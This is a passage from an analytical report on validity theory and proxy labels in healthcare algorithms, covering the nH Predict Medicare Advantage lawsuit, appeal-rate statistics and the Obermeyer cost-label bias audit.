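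Messick thought Kane's method helpful but warned that someone could leave an assumption out of the chain. He noted that Kane himself had not examined how the algebra test combined different skills. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. A single "need score" for Medicare coverage would have the same problem. A patient with very complex needs twice a week might outscore a patient with a simpler skilled need every day, although only the second meets the daily condition. Checking the completed chain against the seven kinds of evidence is a good way to catch such omissions.

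### Whether validity should include consequences

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects much of this tradition. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, a thermometer is still a valid measure of temperature when an employer uses it to choose staff, because the fault lies in the employer's decision rather than in the measurement.

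In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek also separates support for a score's meaning from support for its use. He argues that using one word for both has held back theory and practice.

Under the causal definition, a score can correlate with need, and help predict it, without measuring it. Older patients may, on average, need skilled care for longer, so a score based only on age could correlate fairly well with need. But a patient's age does not change when her need ends. A forecast made once, at admission, has a similar limitation because it cannot respond to later changes in her condition.

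The definition is harder to apply when it is unclear whether the attribute exists as one thing. "Health need" might be a label for several qualities, as it was for the patients competing for places in the nurse programme. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach as a compromise for testing the abilities of language models. It argues that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, so the objection that the attribute may not exist does not apply. The paper accepts that such a network is difficult to build for a complex construct such as reasoning.

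A reviewer's theory of validity affects what she checks. If she follows Cronbach and Meehl, she tests a pattern of predicted relationships. If she follows Borsboom and colleagues, she looks for patients whose need changed while their insurance and housing stayed the same, and checks whether their scores changed too. If the scores responded to need, she could call the measure valid and treat harmful uses as a separate issue. If she follows Messick or Kane, she can't finish judging validity without examining the denials, and she needs a new argument for each new use of the score.

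The safest way to approve a system is to record separately what the score measures and whether this use of it is justified, and to require a satisfactory answer to both questions. Which answer is called "validity" matters less. The danger is that a buyer will take a vendor's good evidence on measurement as permission to deny claims.

### Is "medically necessary" a construct?

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute that people are thought to have and that shows up in their test performance. Eligibility for coverage does not fit that description well, because it is a conclusion that someone reaches by applying a rule to facts about a patient. If regulators changed the meaning of "daily" nursing from seven days a week to five, a patient who needed a nurse five days a week could become eligible with no change in her health.

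Some of those facts involve constructs, such as a patient's risk of complications and her ability to function. A developer could build measures of these constructs and test those measures with the methods above. The plain facts in the rule only need checking in documents, and someone still has to judge questions such as hardship.

Messick applied construct validity to any interpretation of a score, not just to theoretical constructs, and Kane's method allows a legal rule as one step in the argument. A defender of a single necessity score could cite both points. They are good reasons to keep using validity theory to examine the score, but neither makes the legal conclusion something the score can measure.

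The difference matters most when a developer compares a model with reviewers' past decisions. Agreement among qualified judges is often the best evidence available in psychology, but in law all the reviewers can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all refuse skilled care to patients who have stopped improving. A model that agreed with those reviewers 95% of the time would still do extremely well in a convergent test.

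## Predicted length of stay and Medicare coverage: the nH Predict case

The lawsuit *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in November 2023, is about whether UnitedHealth used the length-of-stay forecasts from a tool called nH Predict only to plan discharges or also to end coverage. The plaintiffs allege that the tool took the place of doctors in ending coverage. UnitedHealth denies ever using it to refuse care, and no court has decided who is right. Forecasts used only to plan discharges need to be accurate, but an insurer that ends coverage because of a forecast must also justify using recorded stays to judge whether a patient still meets Medicare's coverage rules.

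NaviHealth, which produced the forecast for Frances Walter, supplies nH Predict. It began managing nursing-facility care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. It also works for other insurers. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but judges and federal investigators still use the old name.

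### What the tool produces and who uses it

The tool estimates six things about a patient in a skilled nursing facility, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

- the abilities she may regain there
- the help she will need from caregivers after she leaves
- her chance of going back to hospital
- her length of stay
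- the intensity of her therapy
- where similar patients went when they left.

None of these is an estimate of whether she meets Medicare's test.

UnitedHealth says that the main users of nH Predict are naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. About 1,500 of them follow patients already in a facility. They use the forecast to plan for discharge, such as by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At a review, a coordinator may extend coverage but may not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

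Another 460 coordinators handle *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval before a patient is admitted. UnitedHealth says these coordinators have not used the tool for that work since May 2023, and that the medical directors never relied on it to refuse an admission.

If this account is correct, no physician denies care because of a forecast, but the forecast can still affect coverage by influencing when reviews happen. Suppose a patient needs skilled care for 40 days, and each review carries a 5% risk of wrongly ending her coverage. With weekly reviews from day 14, she faces four before day 40, and her risk of wrongly losing coverage is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If a longer forecast had moved the first review to day 28, she would face two, and the risk would be about 10%. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. Comparing review dates with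 forecasts would show how often coordinators depart from the tool.

### Allegations, denials and findings

The plaintiffs set out their case in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). UnitedHealth Group replied paragraph by paragraph, most recently in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

| Subject | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth's position | What others have found |
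|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a stay | The forecast fixes the moment when payment stops | Only physicians deny coverage, without relying on the tool | No court has ruled on this |
| Staff targets | Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined or fired those who deviated | Denies it | STAT reported the target; the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce staff records |
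| Refusing admission | The tool recommends refusals | Medical directors never relied on it, and coordinators stopped using it in May 2023 | No court has ruled on this |
| Appeals | Patients win over 90% of the time | Denies it | Federal investigators found a similar figure for refused admissions, but not for ended stays |

UnitedHealth's denials are hard to interpret because each one responds to a whole paragraph of the complaint. In the paragraph on targets, the plaintiffs also allege that managers meant to limit their staff's discretion and fired people who deviated. UnitedHealth may be disputing that the target existed, or only the plaintiffs' account of its purpose and effects.

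UnitedHealth has consistently denied using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. A judge's 2025 summary misreports this as a denial of "any use of nH Predict", although a company spokesperson had described the tool as a guide for providers and families in a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth admits that it paid for his nursing-facility care from 1 to 20 July that year and not afterwards. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later. The plaintiffs say that nobody at the insurer reviewed the records of his weakness and limited movement. UnitedHealth denies this, and the plaintiffs' medical histories don't settle how it used nH Predict.

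Glennette Kell entered a facility on 30 August 2023 with metal pins holding her leg still. Her insurer said coverage would end on 16 September. She appealed to an independent reviewer, which found it was not appropriate to end skilled nursing. By then the insurer had issued a second denial. In October the same reviewer decided that she no longer needed skilled care.

STAT compared Frances Walter's predicted discharge date with the day payment stopped. Neither of these accounts includes a predicted date, so nobody can make the same comparison. Both also rely heavily on the patient being unfit to go home, which on its own does not meet Medicare's test.

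The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) summarised its staff's October 2024 report in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare. For the report, the subcommittee examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2022, and its refusal rate more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The insurers insisted that people made every final denial, but the investigators described ways in which employees may have felt pressure to follow the software's recommendations.

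The doubling is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase. NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in the same years. It is also unclear when the increase began. The senators count from the purchase in 2020, whereas a court order in the Lokken case places the increase after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Monthly refusal rates starting before July 2019 would help, particularly if they separated out the cases in which coordinators had used the tool.

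### What the lawsuit can decide

Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Judge John Tunheim excused them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the last stages so that nobody could finish the process. Judges must assume such allegations are true at that stage of a case, so his decision does not establish that UnitedHealth did this.

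Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare standards override state law on how Medicare Advantage plans operate. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the contractual duty of good faith. UnitedHealth told members in its coverage documents that its clinical staff and physicians made decisions about their care. Tunheim reasoned that a court could check the company's compliance with those documents without judging what Medicare required. In June 2025 he confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the documents' terms.

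The trial would therefore be about who made the coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software ended their coverage, even if every patient had stopped meeting Medicare's criteria by then. If UnitedHealth showed that physicians decided, it could win even if some applied the wrong test, such as whether the patient was still improving. Neither result would establish whether a length-of-stay forecast is good evidence about a patient's need for skilled care.

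In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors.

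Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That is a reasonable view of those claims, but anyone filling in a target record for the tool would need most of that material, so the case may end without the plaintiffs learning exactly what the tool predicts. Elkins left for later the question of whether UnitedHealth used the tool to decide coverage.

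The dispute has since moved further from Medicare's criteria. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs give overpaid premiums as one measure of damages, arguing that members paid for a review by clinicians and did not get it. On that theory, a member would not have to show that she still needed care when her coverage ended.

UnitedHealth wanted to use the *filed-rate doctrine*, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, as a defense. Elkins allowed the defense on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). In its answer, filed three days after the order, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not yet certified the case as a class action.

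### A correct forecast used as a limit

Setting aside for now what UnitedHealth did, suppose an insurer has a better model than one trained on departure dates, one that forecasts the day on which a patient's need for daily skilled care ends. It forecasts 17 days for each of 100 patients it cannot tell apart. This is the correct median, so as many of them need less time as need more. The insurer stops paying after day 17, and patients who need fewer days leave when they are ready.

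| Last day on which the patient needs daily skilled care | Patients | Effect of the limit on each patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | None |
| 14 | 20 | None |
| 17 | 10 | None |
| 24 | 25 | Loses 7 days |
| 35 | 20 | Loses 18 days |

The limit ends coverage too early for 45 of the 100 patients. If nobody's need had ended on exactly day 17, the number would have been 50. The patients need 2,000 days of care in total, and the limit removes 535 of those days, or 27%. The insurer saves money even though the forecast is unbiased, because the limit shortens long stays without lengthening short ones.

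A developer can end up with a median without choosing one, because a model trained to minimise the average size of its errors in days learns to predict the median. One trained to minimise the average squared error learns to predict the mean, which is 20 days here. A 20-day limit would still end coverage too early for the same 45 patients, though they would lose fewer days. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict's output as an "estimated SNF length of stay", which does not specify which kind of average it is.

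More information about each patient would solve part of the problem. If the model could distinguish patients with infected wounds, it could give them longer forecasts, and they would lose fewer days of coverage. But the model still could not tell some patients apart, even though they would recover at different speeds. A limit set at the median for each such group would still be too short for up to half of its patients.

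The target STAT reported applied to stays overall rather than to each patient, so staff can balance one long stay against several short ones. Whether this is enough to avoid cutting needed care depends on whether the forecast is a median or a mean. With a median forecast of 17 days for each of these 100 patients, the projected total is 1,700 days, or 1,717 with a 1% margin. The patients need 2,000 days, so staff could meet the target only by cutting 283 days of needed care. With a mean forecast of 20 days, the projected total would be 2,000, and staff could meet the target without reducing the total days of care.

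Even forecasts that are correct on average can create pressure to shorten stays when a coordinator has few patients. A coordinator with ten patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, has a projected total of 170 days and a margin of 1.7 days, or 1%. If one patient needs ten extra days, the other nine stays must be at least 8.3 days shorter in total than forecast. This matters only if managers judge coordinators individually, which the staff records in the Lokken case might show.

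### Errors in both directions

Two hypothetical patients each have a predicted stay of 17 days, based on when past patients left. The first had a stroke and is no longer improving, but she needs daily skilled care through day 40 to keep from getting worse. The second had a hip operation and needs daily skilled care only through day 11, but she stays until day 17 because her home aide cannot start sooner.

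If the insurer pays for exactly 17 days of care for each patient, it refuses to pay for 23 days that Medicare's rules cover for the first patient, and it pays for six days that the rules don't cover for the second.

Only the first patient has a reason to appeal. The second loses nothing immediately, although the extra days may count towards Medicare's 100-day limit. Appeals can therefore reveal coverage that ended too early but almost never coverage that went on too long. An insurer that adjusted its model using successful appeals would lengthen some forecasts but have no similar evidence for shortening others.

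### What shortened stays teach the model

Decision dependency can shorten the forecasts. Suppose that, among the same 100 patients, insurers had stopped paying on day 12 for the 25 who needed care until day 24, and those patients had left. The median recorded stay would be 13 days instead of 17, although nobody's health had changed. A model trained on these records would forecast shorter stays for similar patients in future, and an insurer could cite the data as proof that such patients usually leave by the forecast date.

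The effect can grow if the insurer enforces each forecast as a limit and then retrains the model on the resulting stays. If the model forecasts the mean stay, the first limit is 20 days. Cutting longer stays to 20 days lowers the mean to 16, which becomes the next limit. The two limits after that are about 14 and 13 days.

A median forecast is more stable. Shortening the longest stays to 17 days leaves the median at 17 days, so the limit would not fall. It would still be too short for the same 45 patients, though, and if staff regularly ended stays one day before the forecast, the next median would be 16 days.

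Nobody outside UnitedHealth has shown whether this happened with nH Predict. The company says the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, and the plaintiffs allege the database covers six million patients. Neither statement is enough to tell how many of those stays an insurer had shortened, or which date counts as the end of a stay.

Lokken's stay shows how much the choice of date could matter. His insurer paid for less than three weeks, but he remained in the facility for more than a year. If the label is the number of covered days, training on his record would push the model toward predicting stays of under three weeks for similar patients. If the label runs to the date he left, it would be over a year, much of which may have been unrelated to a need for skilled care. UnitedHealth's design documents might show which date its developers used, even without the data.

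### Denied admissions and overturned appeals

In June 2026, the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) published figures on refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests from June 2024. The data came from 19 organisations with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026).

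These organisations denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. NaviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. NaviHealth issued about seven of every twelve denials. The insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed.

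It would be a mistake to conclude that 95% of all denials were wrong, because most people never appealed. If an overturned denial was wrong and an upheld one was right, 1,000 denials divide up as follows:

| What happened to the denial | Number | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient appealed and the insurer overturned it | 171 | Yes |
| The patient appealed and the insurer upheld it | 9 | No |
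| Nobody appealed | 820 | Unknown |

At least 171 of the 1,000 refusals (17%) were wrong. If another 820 were wrong too, the total would be 991 (99%). The insurers wrongly refused between 2% and 12% of all admission requests.

The true figure probably falls between these extremes. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make errors less common among the other 820 denials. But some very ill patients have nobody to appeal for them, and their cases could be just as strong. If 30% of those 820 denials were wrong, the overall share of wrong denials would be 42%. Finding the true figure would require reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials.

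The range also depends on treating each overturned denial as an error. The Inspector General treats it that way, and the senators' letter quotes a passage saying that each overturned denial concerned services that were medically necessary and covered. In some cases, though, the facility may have sent notes on appeal that were missing from the first request, or the insurer may have decided that contesting the appeal would cost more than paying. If either happened often, fewer than 17% of the original decisions may have been wrong on the evidence available at the time.

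The senators read the new figures as a sign that the problem had, if anything, grown, but UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing-facility admissions is thin evidence of that. The rate was 12.6% for all of 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, and a difference that small between a year and a single month could easily be chance. The finding that the company reversed 99.7% of appealed denials is much more troubling.

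### Why these figures are not evidence about nH Predict

The Inspector General counted decisions about whether a patient could enter a facility. The main allegation about nH Predict is that it determined when a patient already in a facility would lose coverage. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators had stopped using the tool for admissions 13 months before the period studied. The plaintiffs dispute the company's account of prior authorization, but even if they are right, the published totals don't show which denials involved the tool.

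NaviHealth also refuses many requests for types of care where it apparently doesn't use nH Predict. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports, from the Inspector General's companion study, that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth submitted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, and Elkins accepted it when deciding which documents were relevant. Something other than the tool must explain those refusals, and it could also explain some of the refused nursing-facility admissions.

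The experience of one plaintiff, Darlene Buckner, fits the Inspector General's findings better than it fits the theory about forecasts. UnitedHealth refused her admission to a facility after heart surgery in November 2023, and she learned the next day that her appeal had succeeded. UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such decisions six months earlier.

In its defence, UnitedHealth says that only physicians issue denials, and it presents their individual review as the safeguard against relying on a forecast. But when denials issued by naviHealth's physicians were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. This shows that a physician's signature is weak evidence that a denial was correct, though it doesn't show that a forecast influenced the physicians.

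In their letter, the senators ask for the number of notices UnitedHealthcare sent to nursing-facility patients saying that coverage would end, and the average stay before each notice. They also ask how many patients appealed and won, and how many of those who won later received another notice. Those answers would test the plaintiffs' claim that patients who win an appeal soon face a new denial. To connect the notices with nH Predict, an investigator would also need each patient's forecast and the date staff first saw it.

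### The alleged 90% error rate

News reports and social media posts often repeat that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the Lokken complaint, where the plaintiffs state at the start that UnitedHealth knows of this error rate. They later say "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand, that patients overturn over 90% of denials through internal appeals or before an administrative law judge. The insurance critic Wendell Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the figure is a share of the denials that patients challenged.

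As with refused admissions, the appeal figures leave the rate of wrong denials almost entirely unknown. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal and that 90% of those appeals succeed. If so, 0.18% of denials are overturned and 0.02% are upheld on appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because it comes from a study of the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. For nursing-facility admissions in Medicare Advantage, the Inspector General found an appeal rate 90 times as high.

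Even a complete count of wrong denials would not measure the tool's error rate. As the table of eight nursing-home patients showed, a denial can be wrong even if the forecast matches the departure date exactly. A forecast can also be off by ten days for a patient whose coverage a physician ended at the proper time.

To measure how often reliance on the forecast led to a wrong denial, an investigator would need three dates for each patient: the predicted discharge, the end of coverage, and the day the patient stopped meeting Medicare's coverage criteria, as judged by a careful clinical review. The sample would have to include patients who never appealed and patients whose coverage continued past the predicted discharge.

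## Comparing the score with closer measures of the criterion

An investigator who knew when each patient stopped needing skilled care could test how closely a length-of-stay forecast matches need. She could take everyone with a forecast of 17 days and count how many still needed daily skilled care after day 17. Suppose 45% of patients with family at home still needed it, but only 10% of patients who lived alone. This could happen because relatives often take patients home early, while people without relatives wait for an aide. Ending coverage on the forecast day would then cut off needed care far more often for patients with families.

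The same comparison works for other scores if there is a measure closer to the governing criterion than the label is. Even a measure that is too slow or expensive to collect for everyone can be used, because a sample is enough.

### Steps in the comparison

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe a procedure for health organisations. In adapted form it has five steps:

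1. Choose a measure closer to the criterion than the label.
2. Collect it for a sample that covers the full range of scores, including people the organisation turned down.
3. Sort the sample into bands by score, such as tenths.
4. Average the measure within each band, first for everyone and then for each group separately, with confidence intervals.
5. Compare the groups at the score where the decision changes.

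R is the score, M is the closer measure and g is a person's group. The group comparison tests whether E[M | R = r, g], the average of M among people in group g with score r, is the same for every group.

The average of M should also rise with the score when all groups are combined. If people with the same score vary widely on M, the score is weak evidence about any one of them, even when every group has the same average.

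A small sample can fail to reveal a real difference between groups. Suppose that, among people scoring near the threshold, 40% of one group and 55% of another meet the criterion. With 200 people from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points. With 50 from each, it runs from about −4 to 34, so the reviewer couldn't rule out that both groups meet the criterion at the same rate.

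Sometimes no suitable measure exists and researchers have to build one. Most US emergency departments decide whom to see first with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. One hospital worried that resource use depends on race and insurance as well as urgency. Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency physicians and nurses there to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The index was better at catching those conditions in white patients than in Black patients. The researchers concentrated on missed cases because an unnecessary early assessment does little harm, whereas a critically ill patient who has to wait may die.

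### An audit of a care-management score

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes offer extra attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments, and are much like the invented one in which nurses visit and telephone patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

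The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment. It asked primary care doctors to consider whether the programme would help their patients above the 55th percentile.

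The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare both cost and illness between Black and white patients with the same score.

| Patients compared | Outcome in the year after the score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | Average cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5% of scores | Average cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

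The cost figures differ by 3% to 4%, so a standard check of the algorithm against its own label would have shown little error. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients also generally had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other readings than white patients with the same scores. The researchers estimated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

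The gap appears only in comparisons of patients with the same score. Overall averages could have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who had slightly higher scores and cost more on average ($8,442 a year, against $7,540). But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the original selection was from one based on illness, but it does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the algorithm had produced its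 scores.

The programme might have improved the health of the patients it enrolled, and this decision dependency could have distorted the comparison. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

The doctors who reviewed patients did little to close the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

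### Why an accurate cost forecast understates some people's need

The mechanism can be written as a formula. Let C be a patient's recorded cost, N the cost of the care she needs, and e(A) an error that depends on her access to care, A:

C = N + e(A)

The error is negative when she goes without care she needs. Now suppose that the score forecasts cost correctly on average in every group, so that people with a score of r cost r on average. Rearranging the formula gives their average need:

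E[N | R = r, g] = r − E[e(A) | R = r, g]

Suppose two groups of patients have the same score of $10,000, but cost understates need by an average of $500 in the group with good access to care and $2,500 in the group with poor access. Their average needs are then $10,500 and $12,500. A more accurate forecast of cost would not remove this $2,000 difference, because it comes from using cost as the label. If the errors in the label were random and had the same average in both groups, average need would be the same in both.

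Obermeyer and colleagues estimated from the hospital's data that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than care for white patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the explanation. Transport, work and childcare can all keep insured people from seeing a doctor. Patients' trust in doctors and how doctors treat them probably matter too. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients took up more of the preventive care their doctor recommended when assigned a Black doctor rather than a white one.

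The formula is a simplification. Cost would be an imperfect label for need even if everyone had the same access to care, because some serious needs are cheap to treat and some expensive care, such as a single operation, leaves little need afterwards.

### Three labels from the same data

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They tested each model on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

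| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first label and the last, so comparing only predictive performance could hide how much the choice of label mattered.

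The right label depends on what the programme is for, so these figures can't settle the choice. A health system that only wanted to find its most expensive patients should predict total cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending more on primary care and help at home. For a programme meant to prevent such deteriorations, avoidable cost is a better label than total cost, although it still misses people who fall seriously ill and don't reach a hospital.

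The researchers sent their findings to the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

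That is a large improvement from changing only the label and keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. However, part of the improvement comes from overlap between the label and the test, because the new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions. Blood pressure and blood test results would have made a more independent test.

### Comparing candidate labels on a small sample

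Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose AEquity, a method developers can use to compare labels before training a full model on each. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. AEquity estimates how many records the autoencoder needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the autoencoder needs very different numbers of records for the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may be selecting different kinds of patient in the two groups.

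They tested AEquity on the same three labels with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data and balanced by race. Each extra point on AEquity's scale means twice as many records. For patients at high risk by total cost, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47, so one group required about 1.4 times as many records as the other. There was also a clear difference for avoidable cost. For active chronic conditions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so there may have been no difference. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under all three labels, but least under chronic conditions.

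AEquity ranked the labels in the same order as the 2019 audit, using far fewer patients. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which answer they hoped to find, and the method has not had a comparable test where the better label was unknown.

The larger limitation is that AEquity measures how similar two groups are under a label, not how closely the label tracks need. A label such as "broke a bone this year" might select very similar Black and white patients but be useless for a programme about chronic illness. Groups can also differ for good reasons, for example if one has more advanced disease.

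The same problem arises with time windows. In national survey data, Gulamali and colleagues found that Black and white people differed less when the label was death within five years than when it was death within one year. That smaller difference would not justify using a five-year window for a programme meant to prevent deaths this winter.

AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference without data on that cause, such as access to care, as its developers acknowledge. When it finds a distorted label, someone still has to obtain a better one, which takes expertise and money. The developers did not test for label bias in their chest X-ray data because they had no better labels to compare with. AEquity is most useful for deciding which of several plausible labels to examine first.

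### When more information makes decisions worse

Developers who have to keep a biased label can still choose the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that including every input that improves predictions of that label, as is usually advised, can make a model worse at predicting the outcome people care about.

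Let Y be true need and Y′ the recorded proxy. One model predicts Y′ from a set of inputs, X. A fuller model also uses an extra input, Z. Measuring each model's average squared error against true need, they showed that

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2 × E[Cov(fuller model's prediction, Y | X)]

Here V, which is never negative, is the additional variation in the proxy that the model can predict once it has Z. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same X, the model with Z gives higher predictions to those with greater need. Adding Z does harm whenever the average covariance is less than half of V. When the proxy is the same as need, the covariance equals V and adding Z helps.

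The condition is simpler for models that add Z linearly. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z rises with the proxy but either falls with true need or is unrelated to it. The same holds if Z falls with the proxy but rises with true need.

Suppose a group of patients all have the same diagnoses and all need $9,000 of care. Half have good access and cost $8,000, and half have poor access and cost $4,000. A model that uses only the diagnoses predicts $6,000 for everyone, which is $3,000 less than they need. If the developer adds last year's costs, the model predicts $8,000 for the first half and $4,000 for the second, which matches their costs exactly. But its average squared error against need rises from 9 million to 13 million, and the patients with good access all rank ahead of those with poor access, who need just as much care.

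Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the public version of the care-management data, which uses synthetic values to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger model had 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, while the smaller had 128, all describing current health. For each model, they counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places were available, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

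A developer cannot tell from the result which of the 22 extra inputs caused the harm. Past spending could sometimes help, since a patient who cost more than others with the same diagnosis may have a more severe form of it. Whether it helps overall depends on how much of the difference in spending reflects severity and how much reflects access to care.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a study in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict stroke. These are not relevant to having a stroke, but they are more common in the records of people who see doctors often.

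The condition involves true need, which developers usually can't observe. In a second example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests to ask whether a model of reoffending should include as an input whether an arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had to simulate the offences, and the answer changed with their assumption about how likely people arrested in those areas were to reoffend, compared with others of the same age and arrest record. Developers who can measure need for even a small sample can test each doubtful input instead of relying on an assumption.

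The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* advises organisations to concentrate on what an algorithm predicts rather than on the variables it uses. That is the right priority, because a model trained to predict cost will not predict need, whatever its inputs. But if an organisation has to keep the label, the choice of inputs can reduce or increase the label's bias.

### Whether illness counts are close enough to need

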